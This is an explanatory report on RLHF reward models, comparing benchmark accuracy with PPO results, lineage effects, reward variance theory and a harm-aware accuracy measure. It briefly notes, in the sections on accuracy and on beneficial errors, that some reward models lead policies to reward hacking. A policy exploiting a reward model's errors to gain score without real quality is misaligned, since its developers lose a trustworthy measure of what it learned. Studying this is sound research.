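Ai2 had seen the same levelling-off in its previous generation of models. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 policy with four reward models that also started from Tulu 2. The reward models scored between 61.0 and 79.8 on the original RewardBench, but the resulting policies averaged between 61.6 and 62.8 on 11 tests. The highest-scoring reward model produced the policy with the lowest average. The policies differed more on one test, GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), where accuracy ranged from 51% to 58%.

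### Why the correlation changes sign

Calculated here from the full table of 17 runs, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result depends heavily on which reward models count:

- about +0.72 over all 17;
- about −0.72 without the three deliberately bad ones;
- about −0.25 among the nine good Tulu-based ones.

The positive correlation depends largely on one reward model. Without the one that scored 6.1, the correlation falls from 0.72 to about 0.21. That reward model is far below the others on both measures, and such an outlier can determine the slope of the whole line.

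The negative correlation comes from a split between two clusters of reward models, so it does not show that accuracy harms a policy. With the three bad models excluded, one cluster has middling benchmark scores and good policies, and the other has high scores and poor policies. The second cluster consists of the Llama-based reward models and those that learned only from Skywork data. Both choices tend to raise the benchmark score, and in these runs both were associated with a worse policy. The first cluster has nine points and no clear trend. Its correlation is −0.25, with a rough 95% range from −0.79 to 0.49.

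Malik and colleagues also tested the 17 reward models on four other benchmarks, and the same reversal appears in each. The correlations with the PPO results, again calculated for this report, are as follows.

| Benchmark | All 17 | Without the three bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| Correctness set of Frick and colleagues | 0.78 | −0.72 |
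| Human-vote set of Frick and colleagues | 0.89 | −0.29 |

This shows that the problem is not unique to RewardBench 2, but the five results are not independent confirmations. The benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.89 or more over these reward models, so they would be likely to fail together. The human votes, which predicted best in Frick and colleagues' own experiment, predict least badly here.

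Best-of-16 results would not have predicted the PPO results any better. Among the 14 remaining reward models, best-of-16 results correlate at about 0.66 with the benchmark and about −0.54 with the PPO results. The three Llama-based reward models were the best of all 17 at picking from this policy's answers, but PPO training with two of them produced the worst policies of the 14.

### How strong the evidence for lineage is

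Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy, and they advise developers to copy the recipe of a top-ranked reward model instead of downloading it. The effect of lineage looks real. Their table includes reward models that differ only in their base model, with the same data, learning rate and number of passes over the data. When trained on both data sets together, the Tulu-based reward model produced a policy that scored 60.4, while policies from the two Llama-based ones averaged 55.2. On the Tulu data alone, the averages were 59.9 and 56.4. These gaps of 5.2 and 3.5 points are much larger than the differences between repeated runs, and they persisted when the team repeated the Llama runs with a weaker KL penalty (0.0325 instead of 0.05).

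The cause is harder to identify. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from Llama 3.1 8B Base and differ only in their later training, so the "different lineage" in this experiment is still closely related to the policy's. Yet two of the nine good reward models started from the final version of Tulu 3 8B, which had undergone DPO and reinforcement learning after the SFT stage, and they worked as well as those that started from the policy itself.

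The experiment did not include reward models more distantly related to the policy. Malik and colleagues used only those that shared the policy's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units a model reads, because a reward model with a different tokenizer is awkward to combine with the policy. The documentation of their code library, Ai2's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, explains that the program stops with an error if the two models' vocabularies differ in size. The experiment also used only one policy. To show that matching matters, and that Llama-based reward models are not simply worse for PPO, someone would have to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with both kinds of reward model and see whether the order reverses.

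The best-of-16 results show that the Llama-based reward models had no trouble judging Tulu's answers, at least at the start of training. The problem must therefore involve something that best-of-N sampling does not use, such as the size of the score differences, the new kinds of answers that appear as the policy changes, or the PPO algorithm itself.

The size of the score differences is a plausible explanation. If the Llama-based reward models gave narrower scores, the same KL penalty would have held the policy closer to its starting point. The result for the top-scoring reward model is consistent with this, since the policy reached 54.5, only 0.4 above its start. Reducing the penalty by a third would not make up for scores that were, say, half as far apart. However, Ivison and colleagues left reward scores unscaled and found their PPO runs quite robust to differences in range.

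### The value network

PPO trains a second network beside the policy, called the value network. At each point in an answer, it predicts the total reward still to come. PPO then compares that prediction with what actually came:

$$A_t = G_t - V(x, y_{<t})$$

$V(x, y_{<t})$ is the total predicted from prompt $x$ and the words written so far, $G_t$ is the actual total from that point on, and $A_t$ is the advantage. Suppose the actual total is 3.0. If the network predicted 2.0, the advantage is +1.0 and PPO reinforces the choice. If a poorly trained network predicted 4.0, the advantage is −1.0 and PPO discourages the same choice.

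Developers often start the value network as a copy of the reward model. If Malik and colleagues did so, every change of reward model also changed the value network, and either could have caused the poor results. They do not report how they started it, but their PPO settings follow Ivison and colleagues, who copied the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the models the policy came from, also used a copy.

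The model used to initialize the value network can affect results. The Tulu 3 team trained a model on GSM8K problems with a program checking the answers, so the reward was the same in every run. Starting the value network from a general reward model gave better scores than starting it from the DPO model, both on GSM8K and on average across all tests. The likely reason, given in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), is that starting the value network from the reward model can greatly improve the first updates to the policy and reduce its drift. Ivison and colleagues traced one case of badly unstable training to a value network that learned too slowly to give reliable advantages.

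But the handicap may not last long. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that a value network that starts from an ordinary reward model becomes accurate within 20 to 30 training steps. The Tulu 3 team's PPO runs against a general reward model used 300,000 answers in batches of 224, or about 1,300 steps. A poor start over the first 2% of a run seems unlikely to lower the result by five points unless it changes the policy in ways that later training cannot easily undo. The value network may therefore contribute, but it is probably not the main cause. Repeating the experiment with GRPO or RLOO, which use no value network, would settle the question.

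### Skywork data and mismatched prompts

The two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork data produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a mismatch between the reward models' training prompts and the prompts used in the PPO runs. This effect is smaller than the effect of lineage. In the closest comparison, with equal settings, the policy scored 58.5 with Skywork data against an average of 59.9 with Tulu data, a gap about as large as the difference between repeated runs.

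The Tulu pairs include answers from the policy, so the Skywork-only reward models, which were not trained on those pairs, missed the policy's style of answer as well as the prompts. Missing the style could matter as much as missing the prompts, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

These reward models had also done poorly in best-of-16, scoring below eight of the nine good ones, so the problem was detectable before any PPO run. The domain scores suggest why. The best Tulu-based reward model with only Skywork data scored 93.7 on Focus, compared with 71.3 for the best one with only Tulu data. On Factuality, the domain that best predicted the best-of-16 results, it scored 62.9, compared with 74.3. Its higher overall score came largely from Focus, which the outcome tests hardly measure.

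Other evidence suggests that prompts matter, though not consistently. Ivison and colleagues added maths and coding prompts to the prompts used to train their reward models. With the Tulu 2 policy, the average score fell by less than one point under each of four reward models. With an 8-billion-parameter policy built on Llama 3 and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the same change lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9, mostly because reasoning got worse. By contrast, when they used only GSM8K training prompts, their best run raised the Tulu 2 policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to 62%. Both of their 70-billion-parameter reward models produced significant gains this way, while weaker reward models did poorly on prompts unlike their training prompts.

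The nine general tests also do not cover everything a developer may want from a policy. *Personalized RewardBench* criticises Malik and colleagues, among others, for using indirect measures of success that are not tailored to what users want. A reward model that taught a policy a better tone or better judgement about sensitive requests might barely raise its scores on these tests, so the similar scores among the nine good reward models do not prove that their policies behaved alike.

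### Reward models from other families

A month after RewardBench 2 appeared, a team from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University published *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), whose results do not fit a strict rule about lineage. The team took four finished assistants from the laboratory's own InternLM family, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They trained each one using PPO with five existing reward models and measured its average score on 20 tests. The table shows the gain in points over the same assistant before PPO.

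| Reward model | Built on | InternLM3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | InternLM2 | +1.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | InternLM2 | +1.6 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | Llama 3.1 | +1.4 | **+1.9** | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | Gemma 2 | +1.9 | +2.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| WorldPM-72B | Qwen2.5 | +4.0 | +2.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |

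The bold figure marks the closest match in the table, because Skywork-Reward-8B started from the same Llama assistant that served as the policy. It improved that policy, but two larger reward models from other families improved it slightly more. The InternLM policy gained most from a Qwen-based reward model, which improved it more than it improved either Qwen policy. Of the 15 pairings across families, 13 improved the policy, one made no difference, and one made it slightly worse. The last two both used the same small InternLM reward model.

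Reward model size clearly matters here, and it hides any effect of family. Some of that effect appears when reward models of similar size are compared across policies. InternLM2-Reward-7B was only 0.1 points behind Skywork-Reward-8B when used to train the InternLM policy, but 1.2 to 2.1 points behind with the other three policies. Similarly, the 20-billion-parameter InternLM reward model was 0.3 points behind Skywork-Reward-27B on its own family and 1.4 to 1.7 points behind on the others. The Llama family shows at most a faint effect of this kind, and the Qwen family shows no consistent one. The table reports one result per pairing, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Sharing a family with the policy may improve a reward model's results by a point or two, but it isn't necessary for good results.

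The two experiments' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Malik and colleagues' three Llama-based reward models also improved their policy, by 0.4 to 2.3 points, which is within the range that Dou and colleagues report for existing reward models. The Tulu-based ones added 5.4 to 6.6 points, but they had the advantages of sharing the policy's lineage and having learned from pairs that included its answers. The reward models in the table were general products, not trained for any of the four policies. Those policies were also finished assistants, with less to gain from preference training than Tulu 3 8B SFT.

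Dou and colleagues also introduced reward models called POLAR. These are first trained to tell whether two answers come from the same policy, then given a smaller amount of training on human rankings. A POLAR model is given a reference answer along with the policy's answer and scores how well the two agree. Its results are hard to compare with those of the five ordinary reward models, which don't have this extra information. The 7-billion-parameter version, which started from an InternLM model, raised the Llama policy by 9.0 points and the InternLM policy by 6.7.

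The 1.8-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of POLAR also performed about equally well on preference tests, but the Llama policy scored 52.7 when trained with the smaller one and 56.3 with the larger. For the InternLM policy, the difference was only 0.6 points, so a developer who had tried only that policy would have seen little reason to use the larger reward model.

OpenAI's early work on RLHF found no need for a close match either. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes using a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size. Results were similar whether the reward model started from the original GPT-3 or a supervised fine-tuned version. But those models were all closely related, so this shows only that the exact stage of training did not matter much, as Malik and colleagues later found within the Tulu line.

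### A preference for their own family's text

Malik and colleagues found another sign that a reward model keeps some traits of the model it started from. For each of 977 prompts, they had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank eight answers, one from each of eight language models.

Some of the eight models write better answers than others, so a high rank alone doesn't show that a reward model favours its own family. The useful comparison is between reward models scoring the same text. Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's answers higher than Llama-based and Qwen-based ones did, and the other two groups likewise favoured text from their own families. The differences were small but statistically significant. Training data also had an effect. Reward models trained on the Tulu pairs ranked Tulu's answers higher than those trained on Skywork's did. The preference for the base model's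 family remained among reward models with the same training data.

This might help to explain the PPO results, although Malik and colleagues did not test the connection. Only score differences between a policy's answers count, so a bonus would cause trouble only if some answers got more of it than others. For example, a Llama-based reward model might give a larger bonus to whichever of Tulu's answers sounded most like Llama, and the policy would then partly learn to sound like Llama.

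Language models that act as judges show no such uniform preference for their own text. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 of them and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three showed no measurable bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own writing, but it cites a comparison of four open model families in which answers from the judge's family gained 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though judges never scored their own output. That is closer to what Malik and colleagues measured, since their reward models also favoured related models.

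The same paper cites work by Wataoka and colleagues that suggests a mechanism. They showed that judges give higher scores to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A model can often easily predict text from its own family, and a reward model built from it could have the same preference. Familiarity with the style of a text would then matter more than which family produced it. This would also fit the effect of the Tulu data, since those pairs had made Tulu's style familiar to reward models from every base.

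## Why a reward model can teach one policy and fail another

A reward model's accuracy doesn't measure how far apart its scores are, but policy-gradient training depends on those gaps. Training also uses only answers that the current policy writes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical theory on these two facts. It implies that an accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly, and that a reward model can suit one policy but not another. That might explain why Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models were good at picking from the policy's answers but poor at training it.

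### Reward variance

For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a reward model $r$, the reward variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's answers to $x$, and $y$ and $y'$ are two answers drawn independently from the policy. The second form is easier to picture: it is half the average squared gap between two of the policy's answers. Answers that the policy almost never writes hardly count, however far apart their scores are. Variance therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model, while accuracy on a fixed benchmark depends on the reward model alone.

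Suppose a policy gives each of two answers half the time, and the first is better. Reward model A scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and reward model B scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both score the better answer higher, so both are 100% accurate. Both also have an average score of 0.5, but A's scores lie 0.01 from the average and B's lie 0.4 from it, so their variances are 0.0001 and 0.16.

This comparison is fair only if both reward models use the same scale. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, without making the reward model any better at telling answers apart. To remove differences in scale, Razin and colleagues had the policy write 10 answers to each of 500 prompts, then shifted and rescaled each reward model's 5,000 scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

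After this step, every reward model's scores have the same total spread. The average reward variance is the share of that spread that lies between answers to the same prompt, and the rest lies between prompts. For instance, a reward model might score every answer to an easy question high and every answer to a hard question low. A policy can't choose its prompts, so it can't learn anything from score differences between them. In the example, A's scores would vary a lot from prompt to prompt but barely between these two answers.

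### Why low variance slows training

The simplest policy to analyse is a "tabular" one, which has a separate adjustable number $\theta_y$, called a logit, for each possible answer. A higher logit makes its answer more likely. The effect of a small change in one logit on the average score is

$$\frac{\partial \bar r(x)}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big).$$

A probability is at most 1, so its square is never larger than the probability itself. Squaring these slopes and adding them up therefore gives

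$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2 \big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2 = \operatorname{Var}.$$

The training objective's slope in any direction is at most the square root of the variance, so when the variance is close to zero, the objective is almost flat around the current policy.

A flat spot at the start might not matter if the ground became steep after a few steps. Razin and colleagues proved that this can't happen quickly, because low variance keeps the objective's higher derivatives small too. Their first theorem covers policies that write one token at a time, as language models do. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time until the average reward on some prompt has risen by $\gamma$. The reward can be the score used in training or the ground-truth reward. Then

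$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{\min\{1 - e^{-\gamma/9},\; 1 - e^{-7/(3\beta)}\}}{8 L^2 K^2} \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, $L$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $K$ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. The variance is an average over the training prompts. In the example, the variances differ by a factor of 1,600. The cube root of 1,600 is about 12, so the guaranteed minimum time is about 12 times as long with A as with B.

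The bound sets only a minimum training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress. With answers of up to 512 tokens, the length used in the experiments, $8L^2$ is already about two million, which makes the minimum too small to indicate how many steps a real run needs. The actual ratio of training times can also differ from the factor of 12. For the two-answer tabular policy without a KL penalty, the gap between the two logits grows in proportion to the difference in scores, so training takes 0.8/0.02 = 40 times as long with A.

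With a KL penalty, training longer may not help. The best policy under the penalised objective is the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. With $\beta = 0.05$, B leads to a policy that gives the better answer practically every time, while A leads to one that gives it only 60% of the time, however long training runs.

Multiplying A's scores by 40 would fix the problem if training followed the exact gradient, but real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, so multiplying enlarges the noise as much as the signal. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change their results. With GRPO, A and B would produce the same updates, because it usually divides the scores in each group of answers by their standard deviation. But if A's gap of 0.02 is smaller than its typical error, GRPO will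 amplify mistakes along with real differences.

### What accuracy leaves open

The other two theorems apply to tabular policies and assume exact gradients. Take any starting policy, and let $y^\gamma$ be an answer whose ground-truth reward is more than $\gamma$ above the policy's current average. The second theorem establishes that two reward models exist:

- a perfectly accurate one under which $t_\gamma$ is as large as one likes;
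- one with accuracy of at most $2/|\mathcal{Y}|$, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers, under which $t_\gamma$ is at most a constant times $1/\pi_{\text{start}}(y^\gamma \mid x)$.

The accurate reward model ranks every answer correctly but, like A, gives them all similar scores. The inaccurate reward model gives one good answer a score of 1 and all the others scores near zero, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy is at most 0.2%, yet the policy quickly learns to give the good answer, provided it already gives that answer sometimes.

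In the general version of the theorem, which covers almost any pair of accuracies, the more accurate reward model can be either the faster or the slower one, so the theorem does not show that accuracy is harmful.

The third theorem brings in the policy. It states that there are two reward models, $r$ and $r'$, and two families of starting policies, $\Pi$ and $\Pi'$, with the following times:

| Starting policy | Time under $r$ | Time under $r'$ |
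|---|---|---|
| In $\Pi$ | At most a constant | Arbitrarily long |
| In $\Pi'$ | Arbitrarily long | At most a constant |

All the policies start with the same average ground-truth reward, so neither family starts out better. Suppose a user asks for help with a bug, and there are two excellent answers, a short patch and a step-by-step explanation. Reward model $r$ gives 1 to the patch and −1 to everything else, while $r'$ does the same for the explanation. One policy writes the patch 30% of the time and the explanation 0.01% of the time. Its reward variance is 0.84 under $r$ and 0.0004 under $r'$, so it can learn quickly only from $r$. A policy with those two percentages swapped can learn quickly only from $r'$.

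No real reward model is this narrow, but a milder version is plausible. A reward model that learned mostly from one model family's answers might separate those answers well but give nearly equal scores to the ones another policy tends to write. Measuring the variance of each reward model's scores on Tulu's answers would show whether this happened in Malik and colleagues' experiment.

### A test with seven rewards

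To test the theory, Razin and colleagues first trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, to imitate example answers. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the ground-truth reward in place of human preference. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with answers from many language models. They trained reward models on about 33,000 prompts and used RLOO to train the policy on about 8,300.

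Five of the seven reward models were trained on preference pairs with different shares of on-policy outputs, meaning answers sampled from the policy itself. The other pairs used UltraFeedback's own answers, which are "off-policy" because other models wrote them. ArmoRM labelled every pair. The sixth reward model was artificial. It copied ArmoRM's scores but shrank them a thousandfold on half of the training prompts, which kept every answer in the right order but left the policy almost nothing to learn from on those prompts. The seventh was ArmoRM itself.

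| Reward used in training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial, perfectly accurate | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The artificial reward model raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. A trained reward model even raised the ground-truth reward faster at first than training on the ground truth directly did. This may be because only about a quarter of ArmoRM's spread lies between answers to the same prompt, compared with 63% for the reward model with the highest variance.

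Across the first six rewards, variance correlated at 0.834 with the gain in ground-truth reward after one epoch, which here covers only half of the prompts because of how the training software counts epochs. On-policy accuracy correlated with that gain at −0.283, and off-policy accuracy at −0.507. The best predictor, at 0.940, was the average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy first averaged over on-policy and off-policy answers.

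With only six data points, chance could strongly affect these correlations. The rough 95% range is 0.07 to 0.98 for variance and 0.54 to 0.99 for the combined measure. The negative figures for accuracy also depend heavily on the artificial reward model, which has the highest accuracy and the lowest variance by design. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy correlate at 0.999, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that someone can build an accurate reward model that trains a policy slowly, but not how often this happens by accident.

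The team repeated the experiment four times with the smaller Pythia-1B, and the link between variance and ground-truth gain was weaker each time.

| Experiment | Variance and training score | Variance and ground truth | On-policy accuracy and ground truth | Combined measure and ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
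| Pythia-1B, different rescaling of scores | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, first trained on UltraFeedback | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |

The theory is about how fast a policy gains the score it trains on, and variance predicts this well. Whether that gain carries over to real quality depends on accuracy, which is presumably why the combined measure usually does best. In the last row, the five ordinary reward models had nearly equal variances, from 0.685 to 0.755, so differences in variance could predict little.

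### On-policy and off-policy accuracy

The five reward models rank in nearly opposite order in the two accuracy columns for Pythia-2.8B. The one trained without any on-policy pairs was the most accurate on UltraFeedback's answers and the least accurate on the policy's own. A developer who tested them only on other models' answers, as public benchmarks do, would have ranked it first. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

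Wen and colleagues found only a small advantage from testing on the policy's answers. The two results may not conflict, because the ten reward models in Wen's study learned from the same pairs with different amounts of label noise, which presumably lowered accuracy on all kinds of answers together. The source of an answer should matter more when reward models have learned from different kinds of answers, as the ones on a leaderboard have.

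### Long runs and best-of-N

The theorems measure the time to a given gain, so they describe the early part of a run, where speed matters most. Over a longer run, the policy's final answers matter more. In the second theorem, the policy trained with the inaccurate reward model quickly reaches one good answer and stays there, even if better answers exist. It would eventually reach the best answer with the perfectly accurate reward model, if the KL penalty is small enough to allow it.

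The Pythia runs, which lasted six epochs, or three passes over the prompts, show the start of this change. With the less accurate reward models, ground-truth reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given ground-truth reward with less drift from the starting policy. A developer planning a long run therefore has more reason to insist on accuracy than one planning a single pass.

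Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so variance doesn't matter and reward model A is as good as B. A perfectly accurate reward model orders the $N$ candidates exactly as the ground truth does, so it always picks the best one.

That guarantee holds only for perfect accuracy. A reward model that ranks the worst of 16 answers first and orders the other 15 correctly gets 105 of the 120 pairs right, an accuracy of 87.5%, but selecting its top-ranked answer returns the worst one every time.

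### Four public reward models and six policies

To test the third theorem, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with each of four public reward models that had very different RewardBench scores. Each training run made one pass over the prompts, and ArmoRM again served as the ground truth. The table's first row gives each reward model's RewardBench score. The other rows give the gain in ground-truth reward, averaged over three runs, with each policy's highest gain in bold.

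| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | *90.9* | *88.4* | *74.5* | *65.4* |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
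| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model was different for each of the three smaller policies. GRM-Gemma-2-2B beat GRM-Llama-3.2-3B on Pythia-1B and lost to it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, by margins well above the variation between runs. The same reversal appeared when the team repeated these runs with GRPO, though the margin on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was small. But RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead on Llama-3.2-1B with GRPO, and all four reward models ended within 0.016 of one another.

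For the three larger policies, however, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B always came first, though its lead on the last is within the noise. It also has the highest RewardBench score of the four reward models, so a developer who picked the top-ranked one would have had the best result for four of the six policies.

Choosing a reward model by variance alone would have worked poorly. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and it always or nearly always produced the largest gain in its own score. On Pythia-2.8B, its own score rose by 0.583 while the ground-truth score rose by 0.094. RM-Gemma-2B gave the smallest ground-truth gain for four of the six policies because it was the least accurate on the policies' answers.

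Every reward model's scores varied less when the policy was a finished assistant. For GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, the variance was 0.562 on Llama-3.2-1B after imitation training and 0.323 on the Instruct version. A finished assistant's answers to the same prompt are probably more alike, so any reward model has smaller differences to detect.

### When a wrong score helps

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, an April 2026 paper, classifies a reward model's errors by how they affect training. It extends the 2025 paper's theory, but four of its five authors also worked on that paper, so it is not an independent check.

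For a tabular policy, the logit of an answer grows at the rate $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$, which is the answer's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average. The logit of a common answer with a fairly good score can therefore grow faster than that of a rare answer with an excellent score. This leads to five kinds of error.

| Error | Condition | Effect on ground-truth reward |
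|---|---|---|
| High score for a bad answer | It outscores the best answer | Harmful: the policy learns the bad answer |
| Middling score for a bad answer | The policy writes it more often than the best answer | Harmful: progress stalls |
| Wrong score below the policy's average | The answer isn't one of the best | Usually benign |
| Wrong score for a rare answer | The policy almost never writes it | Benign |
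| Low score for a mediocre answer | The policy writes it more often than the best answer | Can be beneficial |

The last row is the surprising one, and the paper illustrates it with a small simulation. The best answer has a ground-truth reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and three bad answers −1 each. In one version, the policy starts with a 5% chance of giving the best answer, a 50% chance of giving the mediocre one and a 45% chance of giving one of the bad ones, so its average reward is 0.

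If training uses the true rewards, the logit of the best answer first grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, while that of the mediocre answer grows at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. By the time the mediocre answer has 95% of the probability, the best answer has fallen to about 1%, and its logit grows at a rate of only about 0.003. The policy therefore keeps giving the mediocre answer for a long time.

If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the average drops to −0.9. The best answer's logit then grows at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 while the mediocre one's shrinks, so the error helps by moving the policy directly toward the best answer.

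This example also shows a gap in the earlier theory, because high variance at the start of training may not last. The starting variance is 0.82 with the true rewards and 0.19 with the wrong reward, yet training is faster with the wrong reward. With the true rewards, the variance collapses later as the policy settles on one answer.

For answers that share no features, the paper proves that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough. In practice, answers share features, and this can reverse the conclusion. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it can bring the policy closer to the best answer, and penalising it could do harm.

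The longer training lasts, the rarer an answer must be for a wrong score on it to stay harmless. That probability threshold shrinks exponentially with training time, so an overrated answer that makes no difference in a short run can still cause reward hacking in a long one.

A test on a real language model supports the idea that a policy can get stuck. Qwen3-1.7B was trained with GRPO to follow two added instructions at once, such as starting the answer with a verb. With half a point for each instruction, the policy could end up learning only the easier one if it started out much better at it. With a point only for following both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the policy started out about equally good at the two, either scheme tended to work.

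### Harm-aware accuracy

The same paper turns this into a measure that a developer can calculate without training a policy. Each test item has a preferred answer $y^+$ and one or more rejected answers $y_k^-$. Harm-aware accuracy is

$$\mathrm{HAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{S} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k r(x, y_k^-) < \max\{\,r(x, y^+),\; \bar r(x)\,\}\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of test items, $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, and $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of 10 answers that the policy writes to the same prompt. Without $\bar r(x)$, this is ordinary accuracy.

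Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.3, the rejected one 0.4 and the policy's own answers 0.6 on average. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because training would steer the policy away from both answers. If the rejected answer scored 0.7, both measures would count an error. Harm-aware accuracy is too lenient when the preferred answer is truly excellent, because scoring that answer below the policy's average does harm that the measure doesn't count.

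The team trained four policies with 13 reward models each, using ArmoRM as the ground truth. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the gain in ground-truth reward, calculated from the published results. It also shows the share of the best possible gain a developer would lose by choosing the reward model that scores highest on that measure.

| Policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, accuracy | Loss, harm-aware |
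|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy was clearly better for the two Llama policies and made little difference for the others. The paper reports that every correlation was below 0.4. Losses fell from 26% and 18% to zero, but this is less impressive than it looks because both drops come from the same switch, which replaced the reward model OffsetBias with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has had no assistant training, the two measures are almost identical because its own answers score so low that hardly any test answer falls below their average. Giving more weight to answers that the policy is likely to write did not help consistently.

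Neither ordinary accuracy nor harm-aware accuracy predicted the worst failures. An InternLM reward model with 1.8 billion parameters was the best of the 13 for OLMo-2-1B-SFT, raising its ground-truth reward by 0.281. But the same reward model lowered the ground-truth reward of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.945 and of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by 0.969. A GPT-4 model preferred the trained Llama policy's answers to the original's less than 1% of the time. The reward model's ordinary accuracy was 82.8% in all three cases, which ranked it near the middle of the 13, and its harm-aware accuracy was between 83% and 86%.

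This is the most extreme case of one reward model suiting one policy and ruining another. Most developers using a leaderboard would have avoided this reward model, since it scores only 39.0 on RewardBench 2. But RewardBench 2 was a poor guide to the other reward models. Even after the team relabelled its items with ArmoRM's preferences, accuracy on them correlated negatively with the gains. A developer who chose the reward model with the highest accuracy there, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, would have missed out on between 6 and 28% of the best possible gain. It came second to last for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so having a Llama base did not make it a good match for a Llama policy.

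### Small policies and a simulated judge

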